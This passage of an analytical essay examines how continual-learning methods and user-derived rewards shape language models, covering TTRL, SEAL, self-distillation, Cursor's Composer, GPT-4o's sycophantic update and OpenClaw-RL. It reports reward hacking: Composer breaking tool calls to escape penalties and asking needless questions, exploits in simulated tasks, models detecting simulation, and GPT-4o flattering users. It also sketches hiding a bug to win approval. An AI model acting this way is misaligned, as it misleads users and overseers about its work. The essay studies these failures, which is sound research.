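Many of the facts a person learns last longer than a conversation but not for life. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, argue that transformers lack anything in between. Attention adapts to every token, while the feed-forward layers, which store much of what a model learned in training, never change after release. They propose replacing each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. A block with period C adds up its gradients over C tokens and then changes once:

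w ← w − η × (sum of ∇L over the last C tokens)

Here w is the block's weights and η is again a step size. If three blocks had update periods of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 tokens, they would update 20,000 times, 200 times and twice while the model read 200,000 tokens. The fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. A slower block may still hold a fact that the fast block has lost, and in some versions of the design the fast block can recover the fact from the slower one. For language, L is the error in predicting the next token, so these blocks do not rank outcomes as better or worse either.

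Developers can start the blocks from the weights of an existing model. A step size near zero then keeps the blocks close to those weights, while a larger one lets them adapt more. Developers can therefore use the step size to limit how far the model drifts from the version they tested.

Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Hope by combining these blocks with a module that learns its own update algorithm, and they report promising results on continual learning tasks. Hope is in one way less like innate reward circuitry than Titans is, because it learns part of its own learning rule, whereas the circuit that computes TD errors in a mouse seems to be in place before the mouse learns anything.

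### Majority votes as rewards

A model can learn about its surroundings from prediction errors, but it needs another signal to learn which of its own answers to repeat. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed rewards from the model's own answers, without giving it the correct ones. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question 64 times and uses the most common answer as the label. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. A standard algorithm such as GRPO, which compares each reward with the average for the same question, then changes the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely.

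This works well if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. It fails when many attempts share an error. Suppose the question is what a $100 coat costs after its price falls by 20% and then rises by 20%. The correct answer is $96, because the rise applies to $80. A model that tends to assume the two changes cancel out might give these ten answers:

| Answer | Number of attempts | Reward for each |
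|---|---|---|
| $100 (wrong) | 5 | 1 |
| $96 (correct) | 3 | 0 |
| $80 (wrong) | 1 | 0 |
| $120 (wrong) | 1 | 0 |

The average reward is 0.5, so training makes $100 more likely and $96 less likely. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer and shrinks the probabilities of the other answers in proportion. After three rounds, the model would answer $100 about 89% of the time and $96 about 7% of the time. The vote would look more convincing each round, although the model had learned nothing new about prices. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a false but popular answer is rewarded and its share of the vote grows.

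Even so, Zuo and colleagues found large gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that specialises in maths, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model trained on the test questions, though without their answers. Training on one maths test also improved its scores on others. On MATH-500, the method did nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the correct answers.

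Zuo and colleagues explain this partly by what they call a "Lucky Hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote found the correct answer to only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When the vote chose a wrong label, the model's mistakes were so varied that most of its wrong answers didn't match that label and correctly received a reward of 0. If the ten answers about the coat had been $100 twice, $96 once and seven other numbers, seven of the ten rewards would have been right.

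That 92% overstates the quality of the signal. When the majority vote is wrong, answers that match it get a reward of 1, and all others, including correct ones, get 0. The gains probably came more from problems where the vote was right, if what the model learned there carried over to the rest and improved later votes. Zuo and colleagues found evidence of this on another maths test, where a smaller model's average score after training was more than 20 points above its majority-vote score before training. Some of the improvement may simply have come from the smaller model finishing more of its answers within the 3,072-token limit, since its answers to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from about 2,340 tokens to 620.

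Researchers have since tried to make the majority vote more reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks answers with an external tool, which can overrule a wrong majority answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses the samples to identify answers that are probably wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards information about less common answers, some of which may be correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to documented cases of training collapse and to the lack of a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

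Only the external tool among these remedies adds anything like the sugar detector in a mouse's gut. As with innate reward, the rule for counting votes is fixed and has lasting effects on the weights, but the votes come from the same network that the reward is supposed to correct. The vote therefore measures the model's consistency, much as the probes in the value-neuron experiments measured how likely the model seemed to succeed.

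### Training text that a model writes for itself

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own study notes and then trains on them. The model reads a passage and lists its implications. Ordinary training on that text then changes a small set of added weights, and the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it again.

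The model learns to write useful notes through an outer training loop. For each passage, Zweiger and colleagues sampled several sets of notes, trained a separate copy of the model on each set, and tested the copies on questions with known answers. They then trained the model to write more notes like the set that had helped most. After two rounds, the model's notes were more effective than notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The table gives the share of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly.

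| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

In a second experiment, a small Llama model chose how to vary a few example puzzles and what settings to use when training on them. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct solution, up from 20% before. But Zweiger and colleagues tested only eight puzzles, and chose ones the model could solve with the right settings.

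While SEAL's outer loop runs, reference answers to the questions provide an outside check. In use, SEAL could keep learning without that check, just as a network trained with RL² keeps learning after its outer loop stops. But unlike that network, SEAL would learn by changing its weights. Each update trains the model to predict its own notes, so it would also learn any false conclusion it had drawn from a passage.

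Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions, so that the outer loop could run on text that comes without them. This would remove the system's only outside check. They are sceptical of methods that rely on majority votes or a model's confidence, because they think the model's present ability to evaluate answers limits such methods.

SEAL also forgot earlier passages as it updated on new ones, with its accuracy on them gradually falling. The outer loop had rewarded it for learning each passage but not for retaining the others. Zweiger and colleagues propose changing the reward to penalize forgetting, which shows how much an outer loop can shape later learning even when no reward operates during that learning.

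### Self-distillation from demonstrations

People often teach by example, without scoring anything. Language models usually learn from examples through supervised fine-tuning, which trains them to copy an expert's answers word for word and tends to damage their other skills. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed a method meant to do less damage, in which one model is both teacher and student. The student is given only the question and writes an answer. The teacher is the same model with an expert's demonstration in its context. Training moves the student's probability for each next token towards the teacher's.

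Shenfeld and colleagues show that this amounts to reinforcement learning with an implicit reward:

r = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

Here x is the question, c is the demonstration, y is what the student wrote, and π is the probability the model gives it. If the student gives a word a probability of 0.2 and the demonstration raises this to 0.6, the reward for writing it is log 3, or about +1.1. If the demonstration lowers a word's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the reward is about −1.6. The model's in-context learning converts the demonstration into a reward function, so nobody has to write one.

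In one test, the model was trained on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which it had not seen in its earlier training. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly after self-distillation, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the figures were 98% and 80%. When the model learned three skills in sequence, it largely kept the earlier ones with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost much of each skill as it learned the next.

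An expert's demonstration gives the model outside information about what a good answer looks like, which a majority vote cannot do. But the reward depends on how well the model interprets the demonstration. A version with 3 billion weights learned less from self-distillation than from copying the expert, whereas a version with 14 billion scored seven points higher with self-distillation. The student can also pick up unintended habits. Some students began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text, because the teacher, which had one, often began that way. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by ignoring the first few tokens during training, which they acknowledge is a makeshift solution.

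Theorists disagree somewhat with these experiments about the advantage of self-distillation. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning on a single task, which would leave retention as the main benefit. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that the original method goes too far in treating the teacher as the complete answer rather than just as a direction in which to improve.

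### How far training moves a model

One reason to care about the size of these changes is that a model's earlier training includes most of what its developers did to make it capable and safe. Researchers usually measure the change by KL divergence:

KL = average of log(p_new / p_old)

The average is over text that the new model writes, and p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and original models give that text. A KL of zero means the two models behave identically on the questions tested.

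On a tool-use task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that text from a model trained by supervised fine-tuning was typically about 3.5 times as likely under that model as under the original, a divergence of 1.26 nats (natural-log units). For the teacher in self-distillation, the ratio was only about 2, or 0.68 nats, although the demonstration had raised its success rate from 42% to 100%. The 0.68 figure describes the teacher, which the student is trained to match, and not the student at the end of training, but it suggests that a model can learn the task without moving as far from the original as supervised fine-tuning moves it.

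*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) describes fast-slow training, which changes the weights less by storing some of what is learned in prompts. The method alternates between two steps. First, a separate model with frozen weights reads the learner's attempts, criticises them and proposes better prompts, and the system keeps several that work well on different problems. Reinforcement learning then changes the learner's weights while it uses those prompts. The rewards come from outside programs that check answers rather than from the learner itself, but the method is still a useful test of how much the weights need to change.

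At the same level of performance, models trained with fast-slow training had up to 70% lower KL divergence from the original model than models trained by reinforcement learning alone. They were also better at learning a new task afterwards. When a model trained on maths by reinforcement learning was then trained on fact-checking, its performance fell to almost 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. A model that had done fast-slow training on maths learned fact-checking about as well as one with no maths training.

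In another run, the task changed every 200 steps, from fact-checking to predicting the output of code and then to physics. During the coding stage, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 18.5% to 21.1%, while the fast-slow model reached 39.8%.

The prompts and the weights contributed different amounts to the improvement depending on the task. In fact-checking, the trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, the original weights with the new prompts scored 10.6%, and both together scored 21.2%. In maths, nearly all the improvement came from the weights. A low KL therefore shows only that the weights have stayed close to where they started. The whole system may still behave differently because the prompts have changed too. The coding agent that refused far fewer harmful requests after reading its own notes did so with no change to its weights.

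### Learning facts that have changed

Most of these experiments add skills or knowledge to a model. A system in long use also has to replace knowledge that is no longer true. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods on this and other problems, all using Qwen3-8B.

To test changed facts, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They trained the model on 500 facts that had changed from one copy to the next and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. Among methods that change weights, online reinforcement learning with GRPO adapted best. The model trained this way scored 1.6 points above the untrained model on average and 6.2 points above it at best, without the steady damage to unchanged facts that other methods caused. Rewriting the prompt produced higher scores on changed facts, but scores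 on unchanged facts fell from 32 to 26 out of 100. Self-distillation did worse, and scores on unchanged facts fell from about 30 to 15.

The ranking reversed in another test, where the rewards were noisy. The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A price can rise for many reasons unrelated to the report, so a well-reasoned prediction often earns 0 and a poor one often earns 1. GRPO became less accurate on both past and future years. Self-distillation stayed at about 50% on past years, no better than chance, and rose to about 62% on future years, although by then few future years remained to test it on.

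These results are not direct evidence for or against the method that Shenfeld and colleagues designed. Their method uses a teacher with a demonstration in its context, while the teacher in this comparison was the model from the previous stage of training. That kind of teacher keeps the student closer to its earlier predictions, which helps when the new data is mostly noise and hurts when those predictions are out of date. The researchers also caution that larger models, or models that reason at length, might give different results.

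One of the eight methods updated its weights from a preset error on each input and then reset them, much like clearing the memory in Titans. It didn't learn the pattern in share prices, but it didn't lose anything either. On three unrelated skills in sequence, only self-distillation finished with every score at or above its starting level.

GRPO's success with changed facts depended on rewards that came from the new Wikipedia text. A majority vote among the model's own answers could not have replaced them. If a town has just elected a new mayor, a model trained before the election will name the old one in nearly every attempt, so a vote would reward that answer and make the model more likely to repeat it. Information about the election has to come from outside the model, through a document, a demonstration, a program that checks answers, or users' reactions.

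## Cursor's Composer: rewards computed from users' reactions every few hours

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, and it has trained two of its models using rewards based on how users react to the models' output. Cursor Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests. The rewards contain information from outside the model because users decide whether to keep the code. Nearly all public information about this training, including every figure on how well it works, comes from Cursor.

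### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Tab runs every time a user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Often the code so far isn't enough to predict what the user will do next, and then it is better to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they used reinforcement learning to teach the model when not to make a suggestion.

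Suppose Tab should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor can then set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion is worth on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25. Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance therefore has an expected reward of +0.15, while showing one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. For any reward g and penalty c, the threshold is c/(g + c), so raising the penalty to 0.75 would move it to 50%. Developers don't have to specify how the model estimates p, because training favours whatever internal estimate leads to more reward. Cursor's actual rule is more complicated and also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

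The training method is a policy gradient, which changes the weights w in the direction that increases the expected reward J:

∇J = E[R(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, R is the reward, and π is the probability that the model gave to a. An accepted suggestion makes similar suggestions more likely, and a rejected one makes them less likely. The average E must be taken over the current model's own suggestions. Once Cursor updates the weights, the old data no longer match the model, so Cursor has to release the new version to users to get new data. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

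The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. For example, if they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 30 of 79.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer can search a codebase, edit files and run commands, so one request may lead to dozens of actions. Its developers train it first on simulated coding tasks. These can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but simulating the programmer is much harder. Cursor therefore continues the training on real use, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026.

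Each cycle starts with a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, which Cursor serves to people who use its Auto setting. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, including how users respond to the model, and turns them into rewards. It then uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights and runs the new version through a set of evaluations, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, the new version replaces the old one and produces the data for the next cycle. Each cycle takes about five hours.

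Cursor has not published the reward function. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, declined to describe the reward used in Composer's training. But he said the live version looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced.

Cassano also explained why Cursor can't skip the simulated stage. People won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback, and live training can only improve a model that is already good. Simulation also gives a more precise signal. Trainers can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, whereas a real user's request normally produces one attempt. If that attempt fails, the model may have done badly or the request may have been unusually hard. Cursor needs large batches to average out this noise. By the usual statistical standards, it would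 take nearly 40,000 interactions with each version to distinguish one whose edits users keep 51% of the time from one whose edits they keep 50% of the time.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
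| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

The improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so some kinds of reward hacking would improve them too. Users may have complained less partly because they waited less.

Experiments on GitHub Copilot, a rival product, show how much such measures can depend on things other than the quality of the code. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that Microsoft trained with rewards from a language model acting as a grader. Microsoft also ran A/B tests on users, whose reactions helped it choose between versions but did not directly train the weights. In one test, Microsoft cut dismissed suggestions per user by 22.4% without changing the model, by not showing ignored suggestions again.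 In another, a new model and new editor software together cut dismissals by about 10%, but the estimates of how much code users accepted and kept also fell. None of the differences in that second test was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Broken tool calls

Composer acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Some calls are invalid, for instance because they name a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of the training data. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

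Suppose the reward is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. If Composer has an 80% chance of failing, the average reward for an honest attempt is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. The reward for a broken call is 0 because Cursor throws the example away, so Composer has an incentive to make one.

| Chance of failure | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
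| 20% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls deliberately, but training could produce the habit without any plan. A discarded example leaves the weights unchanged, but an honest attempt that fails changes them so that further honest attempts at similar tasks are less likely. Since the probabilities of everything the model might do add up to 1, broken calls then become more likely. Suppose Composer starts out breaking 5% of its calls on hard tasks, and each round of failures halves the odds of an honest attempt. After five rounds, it would break about 63% of them without ever having been rewarded for a broken call.

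The habit requires the model to distinguish tasks it will probably fail from those it will probably complete. This requirement is not demanding, since the value neurons that Xu and colleagues found in other language models contain a rough forecast of whether the model will succeed.

Cursor fixed the fault by including broken calls as negative examples. With the numbers above, an honest attempt then has a higher expected reward than a broken call unless failure is certain.

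### Questions in place of edits

The second hack was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request.

Tab's reward for showing nothing was also 0, and there it worked as intended. Users don't ask Tab for suggestions, so they lose little when it shows none. But a Composer user has asked for some work, and a needless question wastes the user's time, which the reward function didn't take into account.

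Jackson and colleagues report that a quirk in their reward function meant the incentive to edit less never reversed, so editing would have kept falling steeply. With fixed rewards like Tab's, the fall would have stopped once only edits with a good chance of success were left. The team noticed the fall through monitoring and modified the reward function, which stabilised the rate of editing. They have not published what the quirk was or how they changed the function.

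Cursor could not simply penalize questions, because a question is the right response to an ambiguous request. Suppose a good edit gets a reward of +1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. Editing then has a higher expected reward than asking when its chance of success, p, is above 50%. If each question got −0.2 instead, editing would have the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 is greater than −0.2, or p is above 40%. Composer would ask less often, but the penalty would be the same for useful and useless questions. To distinguish them, the reward would have to depend on how the task turned out after the user answered.

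### Whether users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because a model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data and turns it into rewards. But they think it is harder to get away with, because real users react badly when they don't get working code, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Each attempted hack, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps them improve the training.

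Live use removes some opportunities to cheat. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a codebase. In one case the model used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct an outside library's interface. When a user asks for a new feature, there is usually no deleted copy for the model to find. Cassano also said that models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and then try tricks to raise their reward there.

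The two hacks in live training are weaker support for the claim. Users who got a broken tool call or a pointless question were probably annoyed, but Cursor discarded the examples with broken calls, and the reward function did not penalise the questions. Monitoring exposed the second hack, and Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they found the first. Cursor also found the hacks in Composer 2.5's simulated tasks through monitoring, with some help from AI agents, so in both settings someone had to look at more than the reward.

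Their argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, and reward hacking happens where it doesn't. Most Composer users respond within an hour of a suggested edit, and even a perfect measure of their immediate satisfaction would miss any hack that pleases them at first.

Suppose a user asks Composer to fix a payment program that fails a test. A real repair satisfies the user 60% of the time. Code that hides the error makes the test pass and satisfies the user 95% of the time, but weeks later the program charges a customer twice. With +1 for a satisfied user and −1 for a dissatisfied one, the real repair earns an average reward of +0.2 and hiding the error earns +0.9. Training would favour hiding the error, and both the reward and the A/B test would show an improvement.

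Other hacks could escape notice in the same way. Composer might write code with a security hole that the user has no reason to look for, or summarize its work so confidently that the user doesn't check it. An edit in a file that nobody reads will stay in the codebase whether or not it is good. Flattery could also raise the reward, as it did when OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval. Cursor has not reported any of these in Composer, but they are cases in which a user would not send the bug report.

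Cursor expects that as agents take on longer tasks, users will respond less often but will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should expose code that breaks before the task is done, but it will also make it harder to work out which of many actions deserved the credit or the blame. Cursor is considering versions of Composer for particular organisations. The users who supply the reward would then share one employer's habits, so if they rarely check for security holes, the reward would do little to discourage insecure code.

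### Cursor's later models

What Cursor has published about its later models is mostly about simulated training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as starting a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The trainers added to these as they watched the model. They noticed, for example, that it had begun to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to stop using any tool except the terminal. They also penalised effort:

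C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort add 2 to the penalty, the next 5 add another 2, and the next 7 add another 2. The penalty for each extra unit is therefore highest on easy tasks, where a user would notice a delay most. So a formula can make the reward reflect users' impatience without any user having reacted.

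For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a way to correct a single mistake in a long session. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake has almost no effect on the final reward. The trainers insert a hint, such as a list of the available tools, where the mistake occurred, and use it much as Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation uses an expert's demonstration. This identifies which action to change, which a single reward at the end of the session cannot do.

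Cursor then began to train larger models with SpaceXAI. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents, followed by reinforcement learning on constructed problems. This is learning from use, but not continual reinforcement learning, because Cursor used the records to train a new model before releasing it. *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on 30 November that the product is now called Grok Build. Cassano said after the release of Composer 2 that live updates were still going out every few hours, but the announcements of Composer 2.5, Grok 4.5 and Grok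 4.7 don't mention the five-hour cycle, so it is unclear whether the updates continue.

### Composer and the four properties of innate reward

Composer's reward comes from outside the learned model, from the actions of users who want working code. But users respond to what the code appears to do, whereas the detector in a mouse's gut responds to sugar itself. Users also learn, so if they come to trust Composer and check its work less, more of its edits will stay in place and the reward will rise even if the code is no better.

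The changes last because each cycle adjusts the model's weights and the next cycle starts from the updated weights. One programmer's complaint also slightly alters Composer for every other user, whereas dopamine changes only the brain that releases it.

The reward rule exists before each cycle begins, and the model's learning does not change it during the cycle. But Cursor changed the rule after each of the two hacks, far sooner than evolution could have. Those changes responded to what the model had learned, so the rule has the first property within a cycle but not over the whole time the model is in use.

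Composer could not edit its reward function, but it could keep a failure from being counted by making a broken tool call. Pain serves to make an animal avoid injury by staying away from danger, and the animal can't disconnect its pain nerves with a clumsy movement just before it gets hurt. Composer had a similar option until Cursor began counting the broken calls.

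## Rewards that taught unintended behaviour: GPT-4o, user-trained agents and coding runs

Cursor noticed one of Composer's hacks because the company was monitoring how often the model edited code. A reward can also change something that nobody is measuring, such as how readily a model agrees with people or whether it respects rules outside its work. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o in April 2025. Researchers have since described similar effects in agents that learn from their users and in models that learn to cheat at coding.

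### Users' approval and the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two posts explaining what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

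User feedback could change GPT-4o's weights only when OpenAI trained a new version. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year, each from a separate batch of training, whereas Composer's cycle took about five hours. To prepare an update, developers test many small changes separately and then combine them in a single model. The training includes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles for its models, and whether users like it.

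The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

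A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

R = (1 − w)P + wU

Here P is the primary score, U is users' approval, and w is the weight on approval. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. Honest criticism scores 0.7 on P and 0.4 on U, while praise scores 0.5 on P and 0.8 on U.

| Weight on approval | Reward for criticism | Reward for praise |
|---|---|---|
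| 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Praise gets a higher reward than criticism once w is above one third. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight onto approval would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would teach the model to praise bad plans. In the last row, criticism still has the higher primary score, but approval outweighs it. OpenAI has not said what its actual weights were.

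Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in A/B tests with a small group of users. But the A/B tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval would be expected to pass them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the release process. It chose to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

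Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting their evaluators' quirks instead of giving better answers. By that description, sycophancy is a form of reward hacking, and evaluators with those quirks cannot be the only check on it.

Reversing the update was much easier than detecting the problem. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which it could do because it still had the old weights. The rollback took about 24 hours and also removed whatever was good in the update.

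OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said behaviour problems could now block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help discourage advice people come to regret, but it would not penalise flattery they continue to enjoy.

### Replies as rewards in OpenClaw-RL

OpenAI decided how much its users' ratings counted, but an agent can also learn more directly from the person it works for. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in this way. The user never has to press a rating button, because the system judges each answer by the user's next message.

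The user's computer sends each request, and later the user's reply to the answer, to a server that runs the model. A second model on that server, the judge, reads the answer and the reply together and scores the answer. The score is +1 if the user says thanks or moves on, −1 if the user repeats the request or asks for a change, and 0 if the reply is unclear. The judge is instructed to count every request for a change as negative feedback, so an answer can lose points because the user had a new idea. The judge uses results from tools, such as error messages, in the same way.

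When a reply contains a useful correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences. The system then uses the hint as Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation uses an expert's demonstration. In the simplest version of the method, the training signal for each token y is the judge's score plus the self-distillation reward:

A = r + log π(y | x, h) − log π(y | x)

Here r is the judge's score, x is the conversation so far, h is the hint, and π is the probability that the model produces the token. When A is positive, the token becomes more likely in future.

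Suppose a user complains that an answer is too formal, so the score r is −1. The hint lowers the probability of a stiff phrase in the answer from 0.4 to 0.1, which gives that phrase a signal of −1 − 1.4 = −2.4. The hint raises the probability of a casual phrase from 0.1 to 0.4, which gives it −1 + 1.4 = +0.4. The score alone would have penalised both phrases equally, but with the hint the model learns to keep the casual phrase.

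Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Qwen3-4B. A language model simulated the users and graded how well the agent's first answers suited their tastes. The agent scored 0.17 before training.

| Training signal | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hints only | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Scores were available for most turns but carried little information. Hints carried more, but only some replies contained one, so training on hints alone started slowly. An improved version of the method adapted the model to its users' preferences in about 10 sessions, faster than methods that store memories or skills as text. No real people took part, and the preferences were mostly about style, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would handle a user with conflicting preferences.

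One simulated user was a student who had the agent do maths homework but did not want to look reliant on AI. After 36 problems, the agent had stopped using bold type and numbered steps and wrote its solutions in a casual paragraph. The result was similarly clear for a simulated teacher who wanted friendlier comments on homework. In one example, the agent's comment before training was just the correct answer, 189 hours. After training, it wrote several paragraphs of praise with emoji.

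The paper is inconsistent about what the student wanted. Its main text describes a student trying not to be caught, but the instructions in its appendix describe one who wants to understand the method and must not ask the agent to hide its help. Both students would tell the agent to sound more natural, and the judge would give both complaints the same score. The agent would learn much the same style either way, since the user's purpose doesn't affect the reward unless it appears in the reply.

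### Developer, customer or user

A homework agent would learn different behaviour depending on who set its reward. A student might reward finished answers that sound like a student wrote them. A school that bought the agent for its pupils might reward explanations and penalise finished answers. The developer might reward whatever keeps subscribers, or penalise help with cheating because of its own policy.

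In OpenClaw-RL, two of these parties control the reward. The server's operator writes the judge's instructions, including the rule that a complaint counts as −1, and the user decides what to complain about. The school, which the student would be deceiving, has no influence. With GPT-4o, users also supplied the ratings, but OpenAI chose how much weight to give them and could reduce it for everyone. An OpenClaw operator could similarly instruct the judge to ignore or penalise some requests, but under the published instructions the judge checks only whether the answer fulfilled the user's intent.

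If each user trains a separate copy, the agent can suit what that person wants, and one person's bad habits affect one agent rather than 500 million people. But fewer people watch a separate copy, and the person best placed to notice a bad habit may be the one who rewarded it. When people share a copy, one user's feedback can change how the model behaves for the others. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher trained the same model at the same time, so the student's complaints could affect how the model marked homework.

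*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites the homework agent as a possible example of learning under poor incentives. It compares such agents to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or better at manipulation when they work in sales. The essay suggests that developers could keep some influence by giving a model a small amount of character training, which is meant to instil stable values and dispositions, before releasing each day's new version. Nobody has shown how much of this training would offset a day of contrary rewards.

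Wang and colleagues also warn that malicious users could poison a model that learns from them by giving it misleading corrections, so the system would need to filter its training data. They add that a personal model may store private information about its user in its weights, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

### Cheating that spread in Anthropic's coding runs

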